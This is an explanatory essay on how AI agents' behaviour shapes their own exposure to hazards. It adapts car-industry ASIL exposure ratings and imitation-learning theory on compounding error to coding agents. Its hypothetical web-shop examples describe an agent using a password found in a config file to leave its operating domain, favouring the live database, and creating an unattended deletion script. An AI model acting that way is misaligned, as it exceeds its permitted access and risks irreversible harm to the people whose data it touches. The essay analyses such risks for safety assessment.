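# Endogenous exposure: how AI agents select and create the situations they act in

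## What does exposure mean in a risk rating, and what does it assume?

In safety engineering, exposure is how often, or for what share of its operating time, a system is in a situation where a given hazard could cause harm. For example, a car with worn tyres is exposed on a wet motorway but not in a dry garage. Engineers have mostly treated exposure as exogenous, meaning that it would be the same whatever the system did. The design of a car's brakes, for instance, doesn't change how many days it rains or how many hours drivers spend on motorways. But an AI agent, a program that pursues a task by choosing one action after another, helps determine its next situation through what it does now. Exposure that depends on the system's own behaviour is called endogenous exposure.

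The car industry has worked out the exogenous version in most detail, and has attached costs to it.

### How a hazard gets its rating

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. It deals with faults, such as a dead sensor or a controller that sends the wrong command. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers dangers that arise without a fault, such as when software misreads a scene. In that standard, ISO (2022) notes that ISO 26262 assumes the intended function is safe. The rating method is in Part 3 of ISO 26262, and the current edition of that part, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), is listed for revision.

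Analysts rate hazardous events, each of which combines a hazard with an operational situation, meaning a type of circumstance in which the system may be operating. For example, the US Federal Transit Administration, which applied the standard to city buses, notes that accelerating too hard may be less serious on an open, straight road than at a junction with pedestrians. Analysts give each event a class on each of three scales.

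Severity (S) is the extent of the injuries, from S0 for none to S3 for injuries that people may well not survive. Controllability (C) is the chance that the driver or someone nearby reacts in time to avoid the harm, and a higher C number means less control. *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2017) gives the thresholds from the 2011 edition. At least 99% of drivers or other road users can usually avoid the harm at C1, at least 90% at C2, and fewer than 90% at C3.

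Exposure (E) runs from E0, "incredible", to E4, high probability. The standard defines it as the state of being in an operational situation that can be hazardous if the failure happens at the same time (quoted in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, 2023). The rating therefore covers the likelihood of the situation but not of the failure, so a car can have high exposure to a brake fault that never occurs.

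A lookup table turns the three classes into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding). Below A is QM, for "quality management", where the maker's ordinary quality control is enough. The table follows a simple rule, which is to add the class numbers. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), the highest possible sum, 10, gives ASIL D. The rest of the table fits the same pattern: 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. (A zero on any scale takes the event out of the A-to-D range altogether.)

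The ASIL rating determines how much work the manufacturer has to do. For ratings C and D, for example, the standard highly recommends running the design model and the finished code side by side and comparing the results. This testing is expensive, and Khastgir and colleagues note that the expense gives manufacturers a reason to prefer low ratings.

The exposure classes can be read by frequency or by duration. The last column shows the resulting level when severity and controllability are both at their worst.

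| Class | How often the situation arises | Share of operating time | Level at S3 and C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Less than once a year for most drivers | No figure | A |
| E2 | A few times a year for most drivers | Under 1% | B |
| E3 | Once a month or more for an average driver | 1% to 10% | C |
| E4 | Almost every drive | Over 10% | D |

The consultancy Kugler Maag explains that frequency applies when a fault stays hidden until a particular moment, like an airbag that will not fire, and duration applies when a fault has an immediate effect, like headlights going out at night. The two readings can give different ratings for the same situation. Merging onto a motorway is E4 by frequency if a driver does it on almost every drive, but E2 by duration if it takes less than 1% of driving time. The boundaries between duration classes are a factor of ten apart, so a tenfold error in exposure changes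 the result by roughly one integrity level.

The same fault in the same brake can get different risk ratings depending on how often the car is in situations where the fault is dangerous. *The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) describes a brake-by-wire system, in which electronic signals carry the driver's command to the brakes. A fault leaves it able to slow the car by only 4 metres per second squared on dry asphalt, much less than a driver who brakes fully expects. In gentle traffic nobody would notice, but with a pedestrian ahead and the car at speed, the shortfall could kill. Suppose analysts rate that event S3 and C3. If cars of this type spend under 1% of their operating time driving fast near pedestrians, exposure is E2, the sum is 8 and the level is B. If they spend more than 10% of it that way, exposure is E4, the sum is 10 and the level is D.

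The same jump appears in real rating sheets. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, assessed a generic lane-centring system, which steers to keep a car in the middle of its lane. Its analysts drew up 48 operational situations from four variables: speed, type of road, the presence of pedestrians, and whether the driver was carrying out a manoeuvre such as a lane change. One of the hazards was steering too hard. At high speed on a divided highway, with the driver holding the lane, NHTSA rated this E4, S3 and C3, hence D. On the same road at the same speed, but with the driver in the middle of a manoeuvre, it came out as E2 and B, presumably because drivers spend little of their time changing lanes. (The standard has analysts keep the worst result, so the hazard as a whole got a D.)

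The regulator limited the study to a system that does not change lanes by itself. The driver decides on every manoeuvre, so the E2 rating is a statistic about drivers.

### Where the exposure figure comes from

Most exposure figures come from general statistics. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) describes a catalogue that the German car industry association, the VDA, compiled from driving statistics. It lists typical situations with an exposure class for each, which analysts can look up. The Federal Transit Administration was not assessing a particular bus route, so it used national average frequencies. It also pointed out that averages can mislead, because steep hills may be rare for cars in general, but a bus with one on its route climbs it repeatedly. Even then, the route determines the exposure, and the design of the brakes does not change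 the route.

Warg and colleagues state the premise openly. For a manually driven vehicle, analysts can take exposure from statistics on typical use, which the function under analysis does not affect. (They go on to argue that this fails once the vehicle makes the driving decisions.)

The premise can survive in methods meant for automated vehicles. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes a ceiling, λ, on how often any one type of scenario may lead to harm of a given severity per unit of time in use. Each type of scenario has an exposure *e*, say once per hour. Within the type, each concrete version *x*, with its own speeds and distances, has a probability *p*(*x*). Write *h*(*x*) for the chance that the vehicle under test causes such harm in version *x*. The condition for passing then amounts to

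*e* × Σ *p*(*x*) *h*(*x*) ≤ λ

where the sum runs over all the concrete versions. Only *h*(*x*) comes from testing the vehicle. The proposal takes *e* and *p*(*x*) as given from outside and stores them in a catalogue alongside the scenario. A cautious vehicle and a reckless one get the same exposure.

Experts also disagree about how to rate exposure. *A Scenario-Based Approach to Assess Exposure for ASIL Determination* (2014) counts exposure among the harder parts of the rating and warns that the standard's example tables may give values that are too high. Khastgir and colleagues asked twelve practitioners, in three groups, to rate two hazardous events for a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h. The researchers wrote rules to guide the severity and controllability ratings but none for exposure, because they expected every group to choose E4. The groups did not all choose E4, and for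 the event in which the pod hits a pedestrian or cyclist, their exposure ratings varied more than their severity or controllability ratings.

Training seems to narrow the gap. For *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled 3,000 ratings from industrial projects and had two engineers review each one after a calibration phase. The reviewers agreed on about 90% of the entries, including exposure, and a senior colleague settled the rest. But this kind of disagreement is noise around a figure that everyone assumes exists. Better data and training reduce the noise, but they don't help if the figure changes with the system's behaviour.

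### The same terms for a coding agent

Suppose a web shop connects a language model to its source code, a command line and some of its servers, and instructs this coding agent to find out why the order page loads slowly. The agent reads a file, runs a command, reads the output and picks the next command, and it may repeat this several hundred times before it finishes. Its policy is the rule that determines what it does next, given what it has observed so far. Engineers can program a policy by hand, but a language model's policy comes mostly from training. ISO uses "driving policy" more narrowly, for the strategy and rules that define acceptable actions, whereas an agent's policy covers whatever the agent does, acceptable or not.

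Working in a private copy of the shop's system is one operational situation for this agent, and holding an open connection to the live customer database is another. The hazard might be a command that deletes records, which destroys real orders in the live database but only deletes invented customers and wastes a few minutes in the private copy. If the agent spends 30 of its 600 steps with the live connection open, its exposure to this hazard is 5%, or E3 on the car scale. The comparison is loose because the car scales cover only injuries, so the shop would have to define its own severity classes.

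ISO 26262 also fits language models poorly because it rates what happens when a part fails, and a language model can issue a disastrous command with every part in working order. ISO 21448 is closer to this case. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* notes that it adds a fourth factor, occurrence, described as the probability of encountering the conditions that trigger the dangerous behaviour. Neither standard formally defines the term. Under this approach, the situation can trigger the error as well as make it harmful.

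An operational design domain (ODD) states the conditions in which a system is designed to operate. For a driverless shuttle, these might be certain streets in daylight. The shop's ODD for its agent could specify this code, the private copy of the database, no administrator passwords, and office hours only. In ISO 26262, according to *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development* (2020), operational situations cover both intended use and foreseeable misuse within that domain. But stating the limits of a domain doesn't enforce them. If a configuration file that the agent can read contains the password to the live database, the agent can leave its domain by using that password.

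Oversight is any arrangement that lets people or automatic checks notice and stop an agent's harmful actions, such as an engineer who approves each command or a filter that blocks deletions. Of the three scales, it is closest to controllability, because it does for the agent roughly what a driver does for a car. A controllability rating depends heavily on who is present. The Federal Transit Administration reasoned that trained bus drivers can cope with a failure better than ordinary motorists, which lowers the resulting level. NHTSA assigned C3 in every case at the two highest levels of automation, where some designs have no steering wheel. An agent that runs overnight with nobody reading its log is in much the same position.

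### Why a general-purpose agent has no list to start from

To rate the agent properly, the shop would need a list of its operational situations. Such a list is feasible for a conventional car part because the part does so little. Warg and colleagues observe that the relevant situations stay bounded for a function that a human driver uses, but become "virtually infinite" for an automated driving system unless its ODD is very limited. Driving is still one activity, on roads and under traffic law, whereas a general-purpose agent may repair a web page one day and answer refund requests the next, while the same model books freight for another company. Users choose the tasks after the developer has released the model, and each customer decides which tools to connect. The VDA's catalogue has no obvious counterpart for agents, such as a table of how much time they spend with write access to live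 customer data. If someone compiled one, it would describe the tasks and permissions of the year in which they collected the data.

The lack of an agreed list also makes a rating easy to distort. The Federal Transit Administration cautions that a highly detailed operational situation can end up with a very low probability, and that analysts should keep their descriptions broad enough not to lower the level improperly. Suppose an agent spends 12% of its steps with write access to the live database, which is E4. An assessor who divides those steps evenly into twenty situations, by type of task and by the table involved, gets 0.6% for each, which is E2. At the worst severity and controllability, the level falls from D to B even though the agent's behavior hasn't changed. Car analysts can hold each other to customary situations and shared catalogues, but the rating of a general-purpose agent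 depends largely on who writes the list.

A company can shorten the list by narrowing the domain, as proposals for operational design domains for AI suggest. It can also count situations from its own logs, but the count will depend on the tasks, permissions and policy that produced it. If the company retrains the model or rewrites its instructions, the agent may start opening the live database instead of working in the copy, and the old count would no longer measure its exposure.

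## Why does exposure depend on the agent once it decides where to act?

Engineers first met this problem in automated driving, where software took over decisions a driver used to make, such as how fast to go and how much room to leave. In 2020 Warg and colleagues argued that the rating method of ISO 26262 does not carry over to automated vehicles. One reason they gave is that the situations such a vehicle meets depend on its earlier decisions, so exposure is partly a result of the design. Their argument came out of a Swedish research project whose partners included Volvo Cars and the parts makers Aptiv and Veoneer. *ESPLANADE* (Warg, 2020), the project's final report, adds that even which situations are relevant depends largely on the implementation.

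### How the braking example becomes circular

The brake-by-wire fault discussed earlier limits braking to 4 metres per second squared. Traffic statistics show how often a human driver needs to brake harder than that, but if software is driving, the frequency depends on how the software drives.

To stop within a distance *x*, a car travelling at speed *v* must decelerate at *v*²/2*x*. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead and the car brakes immediately. At 50 km/h it would have to decelerate at 6.4 metres per second squared, which the weakened brakes can't manage, so it would still be doing about 31 km/h when it reached the pedestrian. At 30 km/h it needs only 2.3 metres per second squared, and the weakened brakes are good enough. The fault is dangerous only at the higher speed, even though the street and the pedestrian are the same in both cases.

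A decision that affects exposure may be made for reasons unrelated to safety. Warg and colleagues imagine a car whose designers tell it to treat braking harder than 3 metres per second squared as uncomfortable for passengers. The car then plans ahead so that it can brake gently, and should very rarely need to brake much harder than 4 metres per second squared.

They see a risk of circular reasoning here. The analysts need an exposure figure before the manufacturer builds the system, but the figure depends on how the finished system drives. Suppose the analysts assume a cautious car and put the need for hard braking at E1. Even at the worst severity and controllability, the table then gives only level A. That level is justified only as long as the car is cautious, which the analysis of the brakes does not ensure. If the manufacturer later relaxes the comfort limit to shorten journeys, the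 brakes may need a higher level than they got, even though the brakes themselves haven't changed.

Exposure can also depend on the fault itself. Warg and colleagues point out that a system with information about its current braking capability can adjust its driving to match. A car that detects weak brakes and slows down spends less time in situations where weak brakes matter than a car that has the same fault but doesn't detect it.

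Using data from human drivers avoids the circularity, but it measures human driving rather than the agent's. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a review of the research, found that some studies estimate exposure from the records of human-driven vehicles, and warned that automated vehicles may drive differently. The resulting estimates could be too high or too low.

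Engineers can work through this circular dependence by repetition. They assume a driving style, rate the hazards, design the car, measure how it drives and start again. Warg and colleagues discuss one proposal of this kind and object that it still needs a complete list of dangerous scenarios. (Their alternative, a quantitative risk norm, limits how often each kind of accident may happen.) Repetition also works only if the driving policy doesn't change after it is measured.

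Machine-learning researchers have faced the same circular problem. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) addresses how to guarantee that an agent stays safe on an old task while it learns a new one by trial and error. Checking the agent on a fixed sample of situations is not enough, because the situations it meets change as its policy changes. The method instead lists every situation in which at least one action is unsafe and requires a safe choice in all of them, however rarely the agent gets there, so it needs no exposure figure. It worked in small grid worlds, such as a frozen lake with holes in it, where someone can label every square and every move. The web shop from the previous section has no such list for its coding agent.

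### Risk as a sum over situations

The general form needs three symbols. Let π stand for the agent's policy and *s* for a situation. The visit distribution *d*(*s*) is the share of its steps, or of its time, that the agent spends in *s* when it follows π. And *h*(*s*) is the expected harm per hour while it is there. The overall risk is then

*R*(π) = Σ *d*(*s*) *h*(*s*)

with the sum running over all situations. Both *d* and *h* depend on the policy, and of course on the world as well.

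In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) multiply the same expression by the number of steps to get the cost of running a learned policy. They also point out that *d* can't be calculated in advance without knowing exactly how the world reacts to the agent's actions. Otherwise, the only way to learn it is to run the policy and record where the agent goes.

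Now suppose a developer replaces the policy with a new one, which has visit distribution *d*′ and harm *h*′. The change in risk is Σ *d*′*h*′ − Σ *dh*. Adding and subtracting Σ *dh*′ splits it into two parts:

*R*(π′) − *R*(π) = Σ *d*(*h*′ − *h*) + Σ (*d*′ − *d*)*h*′

The handling term, Σ *d*(*h*′ − *h*), is how much risk would have changed if the agent had kept visiting the same situations and only acted differently in them. The exposure term, Σ (*d*′ − *d*)*h*′, is the change in risk that comes from visiting different situations. Exposure is exogenous when *d*′ = *d* for any policy the developer might choose, so the exposure term is zero. The pass-fail criterion for automated vehicles in the previous section assumes that exposure is exogenous.

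An example with invented numbers shows what the assumption can hide. The web shop sorts its agent's time into ordinary, hard and hazardous situations, and measures harm by the number of serious incidents. A new version of the agent causes half as much harm as the old one in every kind of situation where harm is possible. But it takes on harder jobs and opens the live database more readily.

| Situation | Share of time, old | Share of time, new | Harm per hour, old | Harm per hour, new |
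|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| Hazardous | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The old version's risk is 0.10 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.0021 incidents per hour, or one in about 476 hours. The new version's is 0.15 × 0.0005 + 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.004075, or one in about 245 hours. The handling term lowers the risk by 0.00105, but the exposure term raises it by 0.003025, so the shop has almost twice as many incidents even though the agent has become twice as good at every dangerous job.

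If the shop had assumed that exposure would stay the same, it would have forecast 0.00105, about a quarter of the true figure. The car industry's exposure classes would not have shown the increase either, because the hazardous share quadrupled from 2% to 8% and both values fall within E3, which covers 1% to 10%.

The size of each term depends partly on which visit shares weight the change in handling. Using the new shares instead of the old ones gives −0.004075 for handling and +0.00605 for exposure here, and the total is the same. Using the old shares has an advantage when the new policy reaches situations that the old one never visited. In those situations *d*(*s*) is zero, so there is no need to guess how much harm the old policy would have done.

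Whether a change counts as better handling or lower exposure also depends on how the situations are listed. If "a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead" is one situation at any speed, a car that starts driving more slowly has improved its handling of that situation. If the list separates high speeds from low ones, the same car has reduced its exposure to the high-speed situation. A developer comparing two versions therefore has to choose one list before measuring either.

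### How far a small change in behaviour can move exposure

A developer might hope that a minor update leaves exposure roughly where it was. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, proved a limit on how far the visit distribution can move, and it is a loose one. Let δ be the average share of the agent's choices that differ between the two policies. Let γ be a discount factor slightly below 1, which makes later steps count for less. The share of time that moves from some situations to others is then at most

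δ × γ/(1 − γ)

The experiments used γ = 0.995, which means looking about 200 steps ahead and gives a multiplier of 199. Changing one choice in a thousand can therefore shift up to 20% of the agent's time to different situations.

This is an upper limit, and most small changes will have a much smaller effect, but a simple case comes close to it. Suppose the old version of an agent never connects to the live database, while the new version has a one-in-a-thousand chance at each step of opening a connection that it then never closes. With the same discounting, the new version spends about 17% of its time connected. In the car industry's terms, it has gone from E0 to E4. Yet a reviewer comparing the two versions step by step would have found them identical 99.9% of the time. The effect is so large because the connection stays open. If the agent closed each connection after a few steps, the share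 would stay well below 1%.

Some training methods treat the visit distribution as fixed with little error. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) estimates how much an update would improve a policy. The exact formula uses the new policy's visits, which are hard to work out, so the method substitutes the old policy's visits and keeps each update small. The error is slight because the method's score for an action already includes everything that follows from it, including where it leads. The harm *h*(*s*) in the risk formula counts only what happens in *s*, so leaving out the exposure term can cause an error as large as the handling term, however small the update.

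### Four routes from behaviour to exposure

Behaviour can change the visit distribution in at least four ways: drift, response, selection and creation. These are working labels, not established terms.

Drift happens when an agent's own mistakes carry it off course. Ross and colleagues trained a program to steer in a racing game by imitating a human player. A good player seldom goes near the edge of the track, so the program has few examples of what to do there. One bad turn can put it in a place that looks unlike anything in its training, where it is more likely to make further mistakes. This buildup of mistakes is called compounding error. Drift doesn't require the agent to have any preferences.

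Response happens when other people or systems react to what the agent does. If an automated car always leaves a long gap to the vehicle in front for safety, other drivers may learn to cut into the gap. The car then faces more sudden lane changes than a human driver would on the same road.

Selection means the agent picks among situations that already exist. The shop's coding agent can test a repair in the private copy or, if it has found the password, in the live database, both of which existed before it started.

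An agent creates a situation when it brings about one that would not otherwise have existed. For example, it might write a script that runs every night with administrator rights and deletes old records. Until then, the shop had no unattended program that could delete records.

A single episode can involve more than one route. The nightly script may lead an engineer to tighten the access rules (a response), and the agent may then look for another existing way in (selection). The routes are still worth distinguishing because they call for different information. To estimate drift, a developer needs to know the agent's error rate and how well it recovers. For selection, the developer needs to know which options are open and what the agent tends to prefer. Creation is the hardest to rate in advance because nobody has listed the new situation or measured the harm it can do.

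### Staying out of danger

An agent's influence over its exposure can lower risk as well as raise it. Suppose the old version of the shop's agent learns to open the live database only when it has no alternative, so that its hazardous share falls from 2% to 0.5% and ordinary work makes up the difference. Its risk drops from 0.0021 to 0.0006 incidents per hour, even though it is no better at handling the database. Halving the harm in every situation would reduce its risk by less.

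Risk avoidance means staying out of dangerous situations, and risk handling means acting safely once in them. Avoidance can solve problems that handling cannot. Warg and colleagues describe an automatic emergency brake with a pedestrian in front of the car and a heavy truck behind it. They see no obvious way to specify a brake that prevents both collisions. A car that had slowed down earlier might not face that choice. They also suggest that an automated car could use local information, such as how often pedestrians run across a particular street at a particular time. A conventional rating uses the same figure for every location.

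Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, give an example of avoidance by design. For an automated car's object detector, they break the chance of a crash into three factors: how often a dangerous scenario arises, how often the detector errs in it, and how often such an error ends in a crash. They write that, in practice, changing the detector should not affect the first factor unless the driving policy allows for the detector's weaknesses, for example by avoiding busy roads because the detector performs badly there.

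That exception may cover more cases than it seems to. A detector that often reports obstacles that aren't there will make the car brake for no reason, and the drivers behind will react. This changes the situations the car faces, even though nobody designed its policy around the detector.

More recent work builds avoidance into the driving rules. In *A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems*, Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues (2026) derive limits on how the car may drive from its abilities, the conditions around it and statistics on what other road users do. They tested the method in simulation with two dangers, a pedestrian who crosses without warning and a vehicle following behind. Testing them together matters because a measure that reduces one danger can increase the other, and an agent that avoids one hazard may spend more time near a different one. The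 sum *R*(π) accounts for this only if both hazards are on the list.

### Drivers choose routes too

One can object that exposure was never exogenous, because people decide whether to drive in snow, which road to take and how closely to follow the car ahead. Khastgir, Sivencrona and colleagues (2017) make much the same point in *Introducing ASIL inspired dynamic tactical safety decision framework for automated vehicles*. They distinguish strategic choices such as the route, tactical choices such as speed and overtaking, and the operational work of sensing, braking and steering. Human drivers also compensate for reduced operational ability with more tactical caution, for instance by slowing down when the brakes feel weak.

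The objection is right about drivers, but the rating method assumed only that exposure was independent of the part under analysis. When a brake is analysed, the driver is part of the surroundings, like the weather. Exposure is exogenous or endogenous only relative to a particular system, so the same figure can change from one to the other when the system's boundary moves. For example, if a lane-centring system also decided when to change lanes, the regulator's E2 for manoeuvres would describe the system's own behaviour, and its makers could no longer look it up.

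Driver assistance falls in between. Khastgir and colleagues note that it blurs who is responsible for which decision, whereas in automated driving the system is responsible for both the tactical and the operational tasks. A driver who trusts the lane-centring may also drive on roads or in weather they would otherwise have avoided. Treating exposure as given was therefore always an approximation, which is good for an airbag but gets worse the more the rated system decides.

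Statistics for human drivers average over millions of people who decide separately, so they change slowly, and last year's figure is usually a fair guide to this year's. Copies of an AI agent can all run the same policy. If an update makes that policy slightly more likely to open live databases, the change reaches every customer on the same day, and the copies' errors don't average out.

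## How do small mistakes carry an agent into unfamiliar situations?

The basic mathematics of drift comes from research on imitation learning, the method behind the racing-game program in the previous section. Developers record what an expert sees and does, then train a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. The simplest form is called behaviour cloning.

Behaviour cloning uses the same method as tasks such as labelling photographs, where a wrong label on one picture doesn't affect the next picture, whereas a wrong turn in driving changes the next view of the track. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that a learned policy influences the inputs it will later be tested on, and they worked out how much this can harm its performance. Developers measure the policy's errors in situations the expert reached, but the policy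 has to act in the situations its own actions lead to.

### How the cost grows with the length of the task

Let ε be the chance of a wrong action at each step, measured in the expert's situations, and let *T* be the number of steps. In the bad case, the first mistake takes the policy somewhere the expert never went, and it gets every remaining step wrong. A first mistake at step *t* then costs *T* − *t* + 1 bad steps. The chance that the first mistake falls on any given step is roughly ε, so the expected number of bad steps is about

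ε × (*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) = ε*T*(*T* + 1)/2

which grows with the square of *T*. A policy that recovers at once loses only the step on which it erred, so its expected number of bad steps is ε*T*.

With *T* = 100 and ε = 0.001, the policy that never recovers has about 4.9 bad steps on average, and the policy that recovers at once has 0.1. The approximation above gives 5.05 for the first policy because it ignores the chance that the policy is already off course. Both policies would score 99.9% on recordings of the expert.

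Ross and Bagnell's bound on the extra cost is ε*T*², which is 10 in this example. This is about twice 4.9 because ε is an average over the whole run, so the mistakes may all come early. If the 0.1 expected mistakes all fall on the first step, each one spoils 100 steps, and the extra cost is 0.1 × 100 = 10. Ross and colleagues add that in some problems the cost does grow in proportion to *T*².

On the car industry's scale, being "off course" counts as a situation. The policy that never recovers spends 4.9% of a 100-step task off course, which is rated E3. On a 300-step task, it spends about 41 steps off course, or 13.7%, which is rated E4, even though the policy and the world are the same. For the policy that recovers at once, the share stays at 0.1% however long the task is.

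Most policies fall between these extremes. Ross and colleagues define *u* as the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost is then at most *u*ε*T*. If the expert could always limit the damage to three bad steps, *u* would be 3 and the bound would be 0.3. If one wrong action can ruin everything that follows, *u* is as large as *T* and the bound is again ε*T*².

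However, ε in this second formula is the error rate in the situations that the learner itself visits. The expert's ability to recover the car doesn't help a policy trained without examples of such recoveries.

### Collecting corrections where the learner goes

Ross and colleagues designed a training method called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to lower the learner's error rate in the situations its own actions lead to.

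1. The expert performs the task, and the developers record each situation and what the expert did.
2. They train a policy on these records.
3. The policy performs the task and goes wherever its mistakes take it.
4. For each situation it visited, the expert supplies the action that would have been right there.
5. The developers add these corrections to all the earlier records and train a new policy on the whole collection.
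6. They repeat steps 3 to 5, and at the end keep whichever policy does best in validation.

In step 3, the expert can also take control at random for some of the steps. Early policies are trained on little data, so without this help they may fill the collection with situations that a better policy would never reach. Ross and colleagues proved that after enough rounds, roughly proportional to *uT*, at least one of the policies has an extra cost of at most about *u*ε*T*, where ε is the error rate of the best single policy on all the situations collected.

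One test of DAgger used a racing game whose track floats in space, so the car can fall off anywhere. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps from the human player, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. DAgger's car almost never fell off after 5 rounds of one lap each, and never after 15. In a Mario game, the cloned policy often got stuck against an obstacle. The expert there, a planning program, always jumped from some distance away, so its records never showed how to escape when right beside an obstacle. DAgger's policies also got stuck in early rounds, but they received corrections for those positions and learned to get out.

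DAgger helped much less with reading handwritten words letter by letter, where the policy sees the image of each letter and its own guess at the previous one. It got 85.5% of letters right, against 83.6% for ordinary training. Only a small part of the input depends on earlier guesses, so there is little drift to correct.

The method requires the learner to get into trouble and an expert who can say what to do whenever it does. Falling off a virtual track does no harm, but the web shop would not let a half-trained coding agent damage its live database so that an engineer could show it what to do next. The shop would have to use the private copy, which helps only if the copy fails in the same ways as the real system.

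### Why later theory gives such different answers

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the penalty for long tasks can shrink or vanish without any corrections from the expert. They train the policy with the logarithmic loss, which is larger when the policy gave less probability to what the expert did. Added up over a run, the loss measures how much probability the policy gave to the expert's whole sequence of actions.

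Suppose there are *n* demonstrations, each as long as the task, and the learner chooses from |Π| policies. The chance that the learned policy departs from the expert at any point in a run is at most of the order of log|Π|/*n*, which does not depend on the length of the task. If the loss from a ruined run is at most *R*, the extra loss is of the order of *R* log|Π|/*n*. When each step can add up to 1 to the loss, *R* equals the task length *T*, so the extra loss grows linearly with *T* rather than quadratically.

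This is compatible with the older bound, because the two hold different things fixed. Ross and Bagnell fix the error rate per step as the task gets longer, while Foster and colleagues fix the number of demonstrations, which get longer with the task. Foster and colleagues' result also requires an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, a set of candidate policies that includes the expert's, and one rule that serves for every step. If the learner needs a separate rule for each step, another factor of *T* returns. Growth with *T*² can also return if the expert's choices vary at random.

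Under those conditions, the result held in experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. The performance loss (scaled so that task length alone would not change it) did not rise as tasks got longer. But the theorem does not cover training an agent on short demonstrations and then setting it a long task.

Both results assume that a policy can match the expert's action exactly most of the time. A policy can do this when it chooses among a few buttons or a list of words, but not when it sets a steering angle, where 12.31 degrees is not 12.30 and every step counts as an error. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that in this setting the error on execution can be exponentially larger than the error on the expert's data. With exponential growth of 5% per step, a deviation of 1 millimetre becomes about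 13 centimetres after 100 steps.

Small mistakes can compound even in a stable system, where disturbances die out by themselves. The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, that the learner can't tell apart using the demonstrations. Each expert's corrections stabilise one system and destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would not imitate either expert, and a learner that does imitate will destabilise one of the systems. In a simulation of such a system, applying no control gave larger errors at first but ended up better than every learned policy.

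For stable systems, the theorem covers only simple policies, which respond smoothly to the current state and whose randomness, if any, doesn't depend on that state. For unstable systems, it covers every method that learns from the expert's runs alone. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that two common practices in robotics avoid the exponential growth, one by changing the policy and the other by changing the data. In a stable system, the policy can commit to several actions at a time before observing the state again. If only the expert's control keeps the system stable, developers can add small random disturbances while the expert performs the task, so that the recordings include recoveries. This second practice doesn't require DAgger's repeated rounds.

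| What the theory holds fixed or assumes | Growth of the extra cost with *T* |
|---|---|
| Error rate per step in the expert's situations | Up to *T*² |
| Error rate per step in the learner's own situations, with quick recovery possible | *T* |
| Number of full-length demonstrations, discrete actions, a consistent expert and one rule for every step | *T*, or none if the cost of a whole run has a fixed limit |
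| Continuous actions, a simple policy, and only the expert's undisturbed runs to learn from | Exponential in the worst case |

A language model picks its output from a fixed list of word fragments, so we would not naturally expect a coding agent's errors to grow exponentially in the way Simchowitz and colleagues describe. It is less clear which of the other rows applies, so that has to be tested by experiment. Demonstrations don't cover a 600-step repair of every possible web shop, and developers now train models partly by reinforcement learning on the models' own attempts. Like DAgger, this trains a model in situations its own actions lead to, but it gives the model a score instead of an expert's correction.

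### Language models that read their own mistakes

An agent built on a language model usually keeps a record of what it has done, and the model reads this record (its context) before each step. Past mistakes are therefore part of the situation even when they had no effect on the outside world.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) isolated this effect with a task that requires no planning. The model gets a dictionary that maps five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn it receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running sum. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous sum correctly, even if that previous sum was wrong.

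All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake, and accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. This decline could have come from the growing length of the context or from the mistakes accumulating in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an entirely correct history, accuracy was somewhat lower than at the start, so length does matter. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors increased, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

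Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but even they got worse as more errors were planted in it. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will tend to continue an error-filled text with more errors.

Reasoning before answering removed the effect. Qwen3 models in "thinking" mode, which write out their reasoning first, were equally accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Telling models to recheck their previous sum worked less well. It helped one model family early on, but it used up the context sooner, and the thinking models sometimes made mistakes while checking. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped a good deal,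 but few real tasks allow an agent to discard almost all of its history.

Later work supports the basic finding but qualifies the fix. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) varied the correctness and length of a model's earlier answer text separately, and each affected later accuracy. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested the same Qwen3 family on a counter that increased by one each turn. The count stayed accurate where the running sum had failed, which suggests that the amount of work per turn matters as well as the number of turns.

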